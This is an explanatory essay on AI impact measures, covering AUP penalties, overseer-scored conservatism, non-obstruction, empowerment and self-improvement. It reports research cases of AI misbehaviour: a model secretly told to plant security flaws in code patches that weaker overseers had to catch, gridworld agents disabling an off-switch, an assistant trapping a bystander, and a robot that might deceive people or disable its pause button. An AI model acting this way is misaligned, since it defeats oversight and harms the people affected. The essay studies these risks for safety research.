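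This affects some uses of AUP more than others. The gridworld agents that planned ahead calculated the best actions under the penalised reward, so the penalty directly changed their choices. The SafeLife agents were neural networks trained on the penalised reward. They learned behaviour that incurred small penalties in training, but this doesn't show that they were trying to preserve their own abilities, or that they would do so in a very different situation.

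One SafeLife result fits this later view. With the penalty, the agents sometimes learned the task faster than PPO, and Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty acted as a "shaping reward", an extra signal that guides learning. If they are right, part of AUP's success came from its effect on training. They also note that the penalty doesn't prevent serious mistakes while the agent is still learning.

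The warning is a reason to doubt that training an AI with attainable utility in its reward gives it the goal of keeping that quantity steady, but it doesn't undermine the definition of attainable utility.

### Overseers' scores in place of the AI's abilities

William Overman and Mohsen Bayati adapt AUP in their 2026 paper *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* and name three limits of the original method. It requires the optimal values of the auxiliary goals, it provides no principled way to choose $\lambda$ to meet a safety target, and it offers no guarantee about how often something goes wrong.

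They keep the form of the penalty but no longer measure anyone's attainable utility. A group of overseers, such as smaller AI models, scores each action the main AI proposes and also scores a cautious default. If $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ is the default, the penalty is:

$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\left|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

The method also adjusts $\lambda$ after each action by adding $\eta(\ell-\alpha)$, where $\ell$ is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it was safe, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=0.3$, one harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel one harmful one, which matches the accepted rate of one harmful action in 20.

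Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target if the default is always safe, every other action incurs some penalty, and the method receives feedback after each action on whether that action did harm.

A test of this used 300 real software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten overseers, each a separate call to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the patches. Each saw only the patch and four random files from the project.

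| Method | Patches chosen with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the least thorough patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always choose the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but safety greatly reduced performance. At the 5% target, the AI solved only 2.3 of a possible 17 percentage points more problems than it would have by always playing safe. The trade-off was milder in one text-based adventure game, where a 15% target reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

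An overseer that knew about the villagers could give a low score to draining their well, even if the robot had no use for water. This is an advantage over measuring the robot's own abilities. However, if every overseer gave draining the well the same score as the default, the penalty would again be zero. The formula would also penalize an action that the overseers considered much better than the default, because it ignores the direction of the difference.

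The guarantee also requires someone to find out which actions did harm, whereas Turner hoped to limit impact without anyone labeling effects as good or bad. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that reliable information about harm is often scarce. They also say that controlling an average rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which were Turner's main concern when he proposed the conjecture.

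## Measuring what people can achieve instead

Designers could measure people's attainable utility directly, instead of using the robot's abilities as a proxy for people's. They would have to specify which people and goals to consider, and how capable to assume those people are.

"People" could mean the AI's user, everyone nearby or everyone alive, and nobody can list everything that people want. The assumption about what people are capable of is easier to overlook, but it can determine whether an AI appears to have helped or harmed someone.

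### The harvest machine

Suppose a farmer can grow 10 tonnes of grain a year with a hand plough. A landowner then installs a machine that triples the harvest for anyone who can program it. This farmer can't program, and the new layout of the fields leaves no room for the plough, so the farmer can grow only 4 tonnes by digging around the edges by hand.

| Assumed ability | Before | After | Impact |
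|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| Actual farmer | 10 | 4 | −6 |

As with the winning lottery ticket, the right key presses are available to the farmer, but only the ideal planner knows which they are.

Even a designer who knows that farmers make mistakes can get the sign of the impact wrong. If the farmer has a probability $p$ of programming the machine correctly and otherwise grows 4 tonnes, the expected harvest is $4+26p$ tonnes, which is more than 10 tonnes when $p$ is above about 23%. If $p$ is actually 10%, the farmer can expect 6.6 tonnes and is worse off. A designer who estimates $p$ at 30% would expect 11.8 tonnes and count the machine as a benefit.

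Underestimating people can also harm them. In a village full of programmers, an AI that assumed nobody could use the machine might withhold it from people who would triple their harvests with it.

### Non-obstruction

In 2020, Turner proposed a standard called non-obstruction, which takes people's real abilities into account. It uses the function "pol" from the work on POWER, applied here to a person. Given a goal $P$, $\mathrm{pol}(P)$ is the plan that the person would actually follow. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if the person would do at least as well with the AI switched on as with it off, whichever of those goals they had:

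$$V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{on})\ge V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{off})$$

If growing grain is one of the goals, the harvest machine fails this test for the actual farmer but passes it for the ideal planner.

In Turner's example, a person who leaves the AI off can choose between donuts and dogs. If the person turns it on, the AI always delivers pancakes. This suits someone who likes pancakes best, but not someone who wants a dog. An AI that always delivered dogs would fail people who prefer donuts. To be non-obstructive for all these goals, the AI has to leave some of the choice to the person. It doesn't need to know what the person wants, because the person will plan according to what they want.

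The standard also covers some forms of manipulation. Turner imagines a shopper who asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up with a blue pair, whatever they wanted beforehand. Even if every other pair was still for sale, the AI has kept the shopper from satisfying most of the preferences they might have had. A measure that assumed optimal choices would miss this, because an ideal shopper would ignore the bad advice.

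How much an AI obstructs people therefore depends partly on how capable those people are. Turner thought that if people were superintelligent, turning on a superintelligent paperclip maximiser might not matter much, because it couldn't do enough to stop them.

He presented non-obstruction as a way of thinking about AI systems, not as a rule for choosing their actions, because nobody can work out "pol" for a real person. The definition also has some odd results. Activating any AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever activates one. If a hostile AI is about to kill everyone, another AI that kills them first may count as non-obstructive.

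One reader objected that the standard could stop an AI from giving useful advice. Suppose a person doesn't yet know whether she wants $P$ or $Q$, and her current plan works well for $Q$ but only 40% as well for $P$. The AI knows of a plan that is 99% as good for $Q$ and much better for $P$. Telling her about it would probably make her do slightly worse at $Q$, so a non-obstructive AI couldn't tell her. Turner's definition can allow a small decrease, which might permit this advice, but somebody would have to decide how large a decrease is acceptable.

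Turner used non-obstruction to explain why people might want an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets them correct it and doesn't manipulate them. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses non-obstruction alongside shutdown instructability, a variant of corrigibility. It proves that shutdown instructability preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user, but this may not protect other people.

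### Measuring control without choosing goals

To avoid specifying goals, other researchers measure **empowerment**, which is how much a person's actions can influence what happens later. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the person's actions and the resulting states. Someone who can choose with certainty between eight outcomes has an empowerment of 3 bits, because $\log_2 8=3$. If the outcome is the same whatever they do, their empowerment is 0.

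The largest possible value may require behaviour that the person would never produce. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the policy that achieves this maximum as a device for scoring a situation, not as a model of what the human will do. Empowerment in this form would tend to be high for the harvest machine because different programs produce different harvests, even if the farmer can't write any of them.

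*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes between objective empowerment, which is the control possible in an environment, subjective empowerment, which is the control an agent believes it has, and true empowerment, which is the control it can actually exercise. A farmer who has watched a salesman program the machine in two minutes might have high objective and subjective empowerment but low true empowerment.

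Some experiments instead use "effective empowerment", which is calculated from the person's own policy and so reflects actual behaviour. However, it can give a low score to someone who is predictable rather than powerless. If the farmer always starts ploughing at dawn, that action carries no information, so its effective empowerment is zero even though the ploughing feeds a family.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

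Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) use this connection with predictability in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They wanted a coding assistant that would complete the routine parts of a program and leave the important decisions to the programmer. Writing predictable code gives the programmer little empowerment, so they trained the assistant to write that code instead.

The method uses a language model to estimate how likely each possible continuation of an unfinished program is, then trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next three pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. The first two together have a probability of 0.855, but adding the third lowers it to 0.513, so the assistant learns to stop after the second.

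This method models the person as a programmer whose next words a language model can partly predict. The method doesn't estimate what the programmer understands or could build without help, and it excludes other people who might use or depend on the code.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant on 554 programming problems, using another language model to simulate the programmer. On average, their method raised the simulated programmer's success rate by 192% compared with a baseline trained on ordinary continuations. The model that simulated the programmer had also written the solutions in the training data, so the assistant's training examples were unusually relevant. The method also beat the baselines on success rate when a different model simulated the programmer.

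They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked alone on a Python problem for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The comparison assistant had no special training, but its suggestions were limited to 20 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process.

| Measure | Empowerment assistant | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
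| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants also rated the empowerment assistant's suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but with so few people this could easily be chance. The results support the claim that people like an assistant that interrupts less and leaves them less to correct. They are weaker evidence that the assistant increased what people could achieve, because they measure what people preferred and how they handled its suggestions. Ellis and colleagues also note that real-world code often differs from the competition problems they used.

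### The bystander in the corridor

An assistant that increases one person's control can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, tested this in small gridworlds containing an assistant, a user and a bystander. In the first layout, the user and the bystander each earned a reward by touching a key and then reaching a star. They could stand on the star at the same time, so both could earn the reward.

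The researchers trained the assistant to increase only the user's empowerment. The assistant had no access to the user's policy, so it estimated empowerment as if the user moved at random, which assumes very little ability. Someone pressing keys at random would almost never program the harvest machine, so such an assistant would assign the machine little value for anyone.

In one layout, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, or it could have pulled the box back afterwards, but its objective gave it no reason to do either.

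When the assistant could only push boxes, not pull them, it helped the user less but disempowered the bystander to a similar degree. In another version, a bodiless assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps. It learned to use the freeze more often as training continued, even though its objective didn't include the bystander.

Yang and colleagues also moved the key and the star to create 110 variations of the first layout. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96%). In the other four, the star was in the hallway and kept the assistant from blocking the way with the box. The 96% rate may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers designed the layout with a narrow passage and a user who started out trapped, and they say that the effect needs a bottleneck of some kind.

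They then trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 harmful variations and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The bystander earned more reward than before, but the user earned less. The assistant also needs to know what each bystander can do, which would be difficult in places like hospitals.

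### Counting the goals that people can really reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that includes everyone affected and allows for human mistakes. They assume that people act partly from habit and partly from imperfect reasoning, and that people may be wrong about what others will do. The robot doesn't try to learn anyone's actual goal. For every goal $g$ a person might have, it estimates the probability $V(g)$ that this person would achieve it if they wanted to. The person's power is then:

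$$W=\log_2\sum_g V(g)^2$$

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable control. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes between them, can reach each outcome with probability at most 1/2, so their power is $\log_2(4\times\tfrac14)=0$ bits.

Under this measure, giving people more options can reduce their power. Suppose a robot offers a person $k$ buttons, each of which achieves a different goal. In the model, the chance of pressing the right one is $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, where a higher $\beta$ means better reasoning. Because the formula squares this chance, power is greatest when $k$ is about $e^{\beta}-1$, or about six buttons for a person with $\beta=2$.

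| Buttons | Chance of pressing the right one | Power of this person | Power of an ideal chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |

Increasing the number of buttons from 6 to 20 has an impact of −0.44 bits on this person and +1.74 bits on the ideal chooser. As with the harvest machine, the sign of the impact depends on the ability we assume. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would add as many buttons as it could.

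The robot also has a reason to check instructions. In one simple case with a human error rate of 10%, Heitzig and Potham calculate that it would ask for confirmation twice before obeying.

The robot's objective combines everyone's power into a total that gives extra weight to those with the least, which discourages the robot from helping one person at another's expense. Here the total can be written as $-\sum_h 2^{-W_h}$, where $W_h$ is the power of person $h$. If two people each have 1 bit, the total is $-(0.5+0.5)=-1$. If one drops to 0 bits, the total falls below −1, no matter how much power the other gains.

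This protection is limited when the person receiving help starts with very little. Suppose a trapped user has 0 bits and a bystander has 1, which makes the total −1.5. Freeing the user by trapping the bystander might leave the user with 2 bits and the bystander with 0, for a total of −1.25, so the robot would prefer this to doing nothing. If it found a way to free the user without trapping the bystander, it would prefer that, because the total would be −0.75.

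Heitzig and Potham tested a learning version of the method in a gridworld where a locked door separated a person from most of the squares. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without being told where the person wanted to go. The gridworld had only one person, so the experiment did not test how the method treats bystanders.

They also found undesirable incentives. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this increased their total power. If it believed that it greatly increased people's power, it might disable its own pause button. It could also become more powerful than the people it served, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand.

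### Who supplies the model of people

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop the same approach from a list of axioms. Their new measure uses the probability that a person will reach a goal and gives less weight to later success. They describe it as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility.

This version takes a model of human behaviour as given. The model predicts what people would do for each goal they might have, and can account for limited reasoning, social norms and what people know about the robot. This makes the assumptions about ability explicit, but the result still depends on whoever provides the model. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves testing to a companion paper.

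Heitzig and Potham warned in 2025 that faulty training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world and lead to wishful thinking about people. For instance, an AI that wrongly assumed most farmers could program would record a large gain in human power from every harvest machine it installed. It would keep recording gains even as harvests fell, unless it corrected its model.

Researchers can check such a model against what people do, but behaviour doesn't always reveal what people value. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, treats people as disempowered when they act from distorted beliefs or from values that are not authentically their own. Transcripts don't usually show someone's authentic values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. In its example, a doctor controls both a patient's access to medicine and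 much of what the patient understands about their own health. This creates that potential whether or not the doctor misuses the position.

The effects of repeated episodes can also compound. People who act on distorted beliefs may end up in circumstances that reflect those distortions, possibly without noticing. If an AI helped cause this, a model built from their later behaviour could represent the results of the AI's influence as what they had wanted all along.

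## When the agent itself becomes more capable

The farmer who can't program the harvest machine can grow only 4 tonnes of grain a year. If a neighbour teaches the farmer to program it, the farmer can grow 30 tonnes with the same machine and fields. By Turner's definition, the lesson has an impact of +26.

The lesson is a **capability gain**, which is a change in the agent, such as a new skill or tool, that adds to the policies it can follow. If agent $A$ becomes $A'$ and keeps all its old policies, its attainable utility in a given state can't fall, for the same reason that the Driller's is never below the Walker's.

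The gain can still be zero for a particular goal. On AXRP, Turner imagined someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, and who could use a step to get an upgrade that adds the missing place. Suppose there are ten places, each with an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The best of nine such rewards averages 0.9 and the best of ten about 0.909, so the upgrade adds less than 0.01 on average. For nine goals in ten it adds nothing, because the place with the highest reward was already reachable.

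Learning changes these figures only if the earlier set of policies excludes what the agent didn't yet know how to do. A farmer who could have arranged the lesson "always had" the ability in the sense discussed earlier, so these examples assume that the farmer didn't expect the lessons.

### Whether learning is an impact

The main reason to count a capability gain as an impact is that people who worry about AI want to know how much power it has before it uses that power. Turner compared three plans for making paperclips. In the first, the agent makes 10 a day. In the second, it takes over the planet, including factories that could make millions a day, but still makes only 10. In the third, it takes over the planet and makes the millions. Few people would consider the first two plans equally safe, even though their output is the same.

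Treating skills differently from tools would also be odd. The spare drill had an impact of +90 on the Walker. If the drill had been there all along and the Walker had just learned to use it, the Walker would be in the same position.

A capability gain can affect other agents before anyone acts on it. Turner described work with Jacob Stavrianos on games in which the players' scores always add up to a fixed total. Two bad chess players could each be sure of winning by playing perfectly against the other's actual strategy, so if a win is worth 1, their attainable utilities add up to 2. If each already plays as well as possible against the other, the total is 1. When one bad player becomes a master overnight, the other's chances of winning fall before the game starts.

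Learning a skill can have an impact on an agent before anything outside the agent changes. Suppose the Walker learns to drill after the landslide, then spends the season bringing 100 tonnes of ore to the road. The lesson has an impact of +90 on the Walker, but the digging has none if it goes to plan, because the Walker already expected every tonne. A neighbour living below the hillside would probably say that the digging changed a great deal and the lesson changed nothing.

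The two views are compatible because they concern different agents. The lesson improved the Walker's prospects, so +90 is the right figure for the Walker. It does not measure how much the valley changed or how much danger the neighbour is in, which also depends on what the Walker will do with the skill.

### Dividing the gain between agent and world

An agent and its surroundings often change together. Suppose a drill has been lying by the road all along, but the Walker can't use it. Over one season, the Walker learns to drill and a landslide exposes the vein. Together, these changes raise the Walker's attainable utility from 10 to 100. How much of the gain came from the Walker, and how much from the valley? The answer below is an original derivation, not one of Turner's results.

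| Order of events | Impact of the skill | Impact of the landslide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill first | 0 | +90 | +90 |
| Landslide first | +90 | 0 | +90 |

As with the spare drill, the later change gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each change 45. Game theorists use the same kind of average, the Shapley value, to divide a joint gain among the members of a group. But treating the two causes alike is a convention, and no fact about the valley makes 45 and 45 more accurate than 30 and 60.

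If $s$ is the valley before the landslide and $s'$ the valley after it, the order matters whenever the following quantity is not zero:

$$I=V(A',s')-V(A',s)-V(A,s')+V(A,s)$$

Here $I=100-10-10+10=90$. $I$ can also be negative. Suppose there is no exposed vein and the bridge is down, so the Walker can collect only 2 tonnes. Either repairing the bridge or learning to build a raft would restore the full 10. If both happen, the first adds 8 tonnes and the second adds nothing, so $I=-8$.

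We could instead measure each change by how much the Walker would lose if that change were undone. It would lose 90 if it forgot how to drill, and also 90 if a slide buried the vein again. These losses add up to 180, twice the gain we wanted to divide between the two changes.

The average also depends on how we list the causes. If the drill arrives during the same season, the Walker needs three things, and averaging over all six orders gives each of them 30. The agent's share is 30 if we count the drill as part of the surroundings and 60 if we count it as part of the agent. If we treat the skill and the drill as a single change in the agent, its share is 45. The total increase is the same in each case, but any claim that an AI's own growth produced half of some increase in its power depends on choices like these.

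### A yardstick that moves

Exposing the vein has an impact of 0 on the Walker before it learns to drill and +90 afterwards. An impact limit that designers set for an early version of an AI may therefore allow or forbid different actions once the AI improves.

AUP can shift the scale further because it divides by the baseline. A gain of 10 counts as 0.1 for an agent that could attain 100 by doing nothing, but 0.001 for one that could attain 10,000. If $\lambda$ stays the same, the stronger agent's penalty for that gain is a hundredth of the weaker agent's. A limit of 0.1 would let the weaker agent change its attainable utility by 10 and the stronger one by 1,000.

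AI abilities now change quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that GPT-5 (August 2025) could complete software tasks that take a human programmer about 3 hours and that Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) could complete 12-hour tasks (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these durations are how long human experts take on tasks that the AI is expected to complete half the time. They don't measure attainable utility, which is how much reward the AI could get for a particular goal.

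Ratios can mislead here too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although each is a tenfold increase. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure.

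Turner noticed in 2020 that dividing by the baseline weakens the penalty as an AI becomes more powerful. He also doubted that equal increases in attainable utility represent equal increases in power. On a scale from 0 to 1, he thought an AI might go from 0.5 to 0.9 just by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but that going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power from people. But dividing each gain by its starting point gives 0.8 for the harmless increase and 0.1 for the dangerous one.

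His 2018 proposal had used a different unit, the penalty for making one paperclip. The AI would recalculate this penalty at every step and express other penalties as multiples of it. If growth made every change in attainable utility 100 times larger, the unit would also become 100 times larger, so the multiples would stay the same. In a related result, the appendix to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that if the scaling term is itself a penalty of this kind, multiplying the auxiliary rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the AUP reward.

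Even with this unit, a more capable AI could do more within the same limit. Turner expected an AI with a solar system's worth of computing hardware to have roughly the same impact budget as before, but it might make several times as many paperclips by using the budget more efficiently. An all-powerful agent could reverse anything it did, so making a paperclip would have no impact and the unit would be zero. Turner's formula would then penalise every action so heavily that the agent would do nothing. He called this result trivial and not representative of how the method would generally behave.

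### Self-improvement under the penalty

Turner claimed in 2018 that AUP would strongly discourage an AI from improving itself in general ways, because a general improvement, such as faster planning, makes the AI better at many goals at once, including the auxiliary goals. Naiff and Goel describe this discouragement as a bonus of the method.

The warehouse robot could attain 10 for stacking pallets and 40 for sweeping. If it found a better way to plan and this doubled both, the change would be 50, as large as the baseline, and with $\lambda=0.67$ the penalty would be 0.67. If a better grip only raised pallet-stacking from 10 to 12, the penalty would be about 0.027. Turner expected an AI to make only the small, specific improvements that its task required.

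Whether the larger penalty would stop the robot depends on how much reward the robot could gain afterwards. In the 2018 formula, the AI's utility for its task could never exceed 1 and past penalties continued to count, so an action with a scaled penalty above 1 was never worthwhile. The 2019 version makes a fresh comparison at every step, so it penalizes the improvement only once. If better planning soon let the robot deliver two extra crates, worth 1 each, the added reward would outweigh the penalty.

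Turner acknowledged that his reasons for expecting AUP to penalise self-improvement were informal, because his setup modelled the agent as separate from its environment and so didn't allow a formal treatment. A reader later asked what would stop a very powerful AI from reprogramming itself to avoid the penalty. Turner replied that this depended on how reprogramming would appear in the model, and that he was confused about how it would work.

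### Penalising improvement at the AI's own task

An AI could become much better at its own task without much change in its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. So in 2020 Turner proposed using the task itself as the auxiliary goal. If an AI seeks power only because power helps with its goal, penalising it for becoming better able to achieve that goal should remove that incentive.

The final version of this penalty was:

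$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V_R^*(s')\mid a\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[V_R^*(s')\mid\varnothing\right],\,0\right)}{V_R^*(s)-Q_R^*(s,\varnothing)}$$

The numerator is how much better placed the AI will be for its task if it acts than if it waits. It leaves out any reward the AI earns immediately, so simply making widgets incurs no penalty. Losses count as zero because a cautious AI may have to pass up opportunities. The denominator is what the AI gives up by waiting for one step. Turner chose it so that the penalty would remain meaningful when a powerful AI's attainable utility changed only slightly.

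Suppose a machine makes one paperclip a day, each with a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. It could spend a day upgrading itself and then make three a day. Once it has upgraded, its future production is worth $3/(1-0.9)=30$, so upgrading today is worth $0.9\times30=27$, and this is its best plan. Waiting a day first is worth $0.9\times27=24.3$, so the bottom line of the formula is $27-24.3=2.7$.

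| Action today | Reward today | Attainable utility tomorrow | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Make a paperclip | 1 | 27 | 0 |
| Upgrade | 0 | 30 | $1.11\lambda$ |

The machine can make paperclips without penalty but incurs a penalty for increasing its capacity, which is the pattern Turner wanted. Upgrading is worth 27 before the penalty and never upgrading is worth 10, so a $\lambda$ above about 15.3 deters the upgrade.

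However, the formula gives the same penalty to harmless preparation. Suppose a robot has to take five steps across a yard to deliver one paperclip, for a reward of 1 on the fifth step. The first four steps earn nothing, and each incurs a penalty of $1.11\lambda$. If waiting earns nothing, the best action incurs a penalty of $\lambda/\gamma$ whenever it has no immediate reward, whether it is an upgrade or a step across a yard. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.17 would stop the robot from making the delivery, while stopping the machine's upgrade takes a $\lambda$ above 15.3. These calculations are also original, but they illustrate an objection that Krakovna made.

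Krakovna thought that this version set the agent's task against its penalty, so that, depending on $\lambda$, the agent would probably either do nothing or just pursue its reward. She suggested a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. Showing that the method worked would require the agent to choose the first option, rather than switch between the other two as $\lambda$ changed.

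Her other main objection was about whose abilities the penalty protects. Impact measures are needed because an AI's reward is usually a poor approximation of what people want. Random auxiliary goals at least cover a range of outcomes that people might care about. She argued that penalising only improvement at the AI's own task can't prevent side effects, even in principle, and she expected it to do badly in SafeLife.

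Turner agreed about SafeLife but said the new version had a different purpose, which was to prevent a superintelligent AI from gaining power over people. He considered gaining power the main way such an AI might have a large impact. He expected that a sufficiently intelligent AI would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, because it would realise that breaking them would get it into trouble. SafeLife has no other agents to gain power over.

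Krakovna was not convinced that power-seeking would be the main danger. She gave the example of an AI that is tasked with designing viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. If the resulting pandemic doesn't make the AI any better at its task, the AI incurs no penalty for the pandemic, but it would incur one for reading biology textbooks. The objection to counting learning as an impact therefore matters in practice.

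The evidence for this version was also limited. Turner had tried it in the Correction gridworld, where it disabled the off-switch only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less, whereas the simplest version of AUP did so whenever $\lambda$ was 1 or less. Krakovna thought one small level was far from enough and worried that readers would assume the earlier results with random goals also applied to the new version. Turner replied that he had clearly distinguished the two versions, but agreed that the new one hadn't been tested thoroughly.

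He also conceded that his equations didn't work as well as he wanted, though he suspected there was a better way to express the idea. By the 2021 AXRP interview, he was inclined to think there was no clean way to stop an AI from wanting power within the framework of maximising utility. He still saw a chance that some measure could penalise very large increases in an AI's ability to achieve its main goal without penalising ordinary work.

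### Where the agent ends

So far, we have assumed that we can tell a change in the agent from a change in its surroundings. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that an agent that is part of its environment and can act on it in versatile ways can in principle modify itself, for instance by changing its own source code. If our description of each state includes that code, learning a skill is a change of state like any other, such as finding a drill.

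Self-modification can also change an agent's goal. Suppose the Walker alters itself so that it counts any pebble as ore, and there are 1,000 tonnes of pebbles by the road. It can now attain 1,000 by its new goal, but the change is a loss of 10 by its old goal, because it will collect pebbles and leave the ore behind. Subtracting the old 10 from the new 1,000 would be meaningless, since the two figures measure different things.

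Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of doing so and judges the future by its current goal. Such an agent would reject the pebble modification. Judging by the current goal also keeps impact well defined, because the goal stays fixed while the agent's abilities change.

Helpers raise a further question about the boundary. Suppose the vein is exposed, the Walker can't drill, and it hires the Driller. If the Driller follows instructions, the two of them can bring 100 tonnes to the road, while the Walker could bring only 10 alone. In general, an agent with a helper can achieve at least as much as the agent alone, provided that the helper can stand aside:

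$$\max_{\pi_A,\pi_H}V^{\pi_A,\pi_H}(s)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi_A}V^{\pi_A,\varnothing}(s)$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_H$ is the helper's, and $\varnothing$ means the helper does nothing. The left side assumes the pair work together towards the agent's goal. If the Driller might refuse or do the job badly, the Walker's attainable utility is between 10 and 100.

The Driller's willingness to help can therefore matter as much as the Walker's skill. We could call hiring the Driller a capability gain for the Walker, or treat the pair as a new agent and leave the Walker's capability unchanged. This choice matters for a penalty because a measure tied to one agent may not include power that the agent creates but others hold.

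## Whether impact is a property of the world

A geologist could call the landslide in the valley large or small without asking who mines there, but the figures of +90 and 0 are each the change in a particular miner's attainable utility. TurnTrout (2019) argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that impact happens to agents, not to the world. On this view, the geologist is describing something other than impact.

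Turner once assumed that impact was a property of the world, and proposed that it is closely related to changes in the identities of objects, as when a vase becomes a heap of shards. Relative reachability also starts from the state of the world, since it measures which states an agent can still reach. Turner's case against such approaches rests on a few thought experiments of varying strength.

### Stars that nobody can reach

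Suppose something jumbles a group of stars that will be out of our reach forever. An enormous amount of mass changes position, but Turner says this doesn't matter to us. Some events that matter a great deal leave almost every object as it was. His examples include losing one's keys, failing an important exam and going blind.

A reader, Ricardo Meneghin, asked how anyone knows that moving the stars is a huge change. An agent uses an internal model rather than comparing two complete descriptions of the universe, as someone with unlimited computing power might. A useful model gives no weight to the air the agent displaces and a lot of weight to whatever affects the agent's goals. Meneghin thought that differences within such a model would automatically provide a useful measure of impact.

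He was right that "huge" depends on a choice of measure. But his own measure takes its weights from what affects the agent's utility, so agents with different goals or tools could disagree about how far apart two states are. The village well would also still be a problem, because a robot with no use for water might give the well no weight.

The example also assumes that nobody cares about the stars. Suppose an astronomer gets a reward of 1 for each day the stars keep their present pattern, with a discount factor of 0.9. Attainable utility includes rewards that an agent can't influence, so the rearrangement has an impact of −10 on her, even though she can still do everything she could do before.

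Kaj Sotala, replying to TurnTrout, gave an example in which impact depends on ability. If someone's money is on the Moon, moving it to Alpha Centauri makes no difference to them, because they can't get it from either place. But the same move would be a serious loss for someone with a spacecraft that can reach the Moon.

### A bonus and a crisis

Turner next argues from ontology, a person's account of what the world consists of. If feelings of impact came from comparing descriptions of the world, he reasons, confusion about the right description should confuse those feelings. He asks readers to imagine having no idea what anything is made of and then receiving a $20,000 bonus, which he predicts would feel just as impactful as usual.

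He accepts that the state of the world determines what a person can attain. He compares this to a calculator, whose output depends on its physical state even though the calculation isn't about that state.

The bonus is evidence against measuring impact in particles, but not against every measure based on the state of the world. The number of dollars in a bank account also stays the same whatever its owner believes about atoms. The reader jollybard made a related objection, that people translate concepts such as "cat" and "vase" when they change their ontology, so the state of the world remains well defined. Turner replied that this was a big part of his own point.

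But translation can require a decision. Sotala's example is the American legal tradition that a landowner also controlled everything above the land, to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes raised the question of where that control ended. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946, noting that every transcontinental flight would otherwise expose its operator to countless lawsuits. The old concept didn't settle the matter, so people chose an answer that served their other purposes.

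To test whether impact depends on the agent, we can change the bonus example so that a billionaire and a woman about to lose her home each receive $20,000. Their balances rise by the same amount, but only the woman gains an important option.

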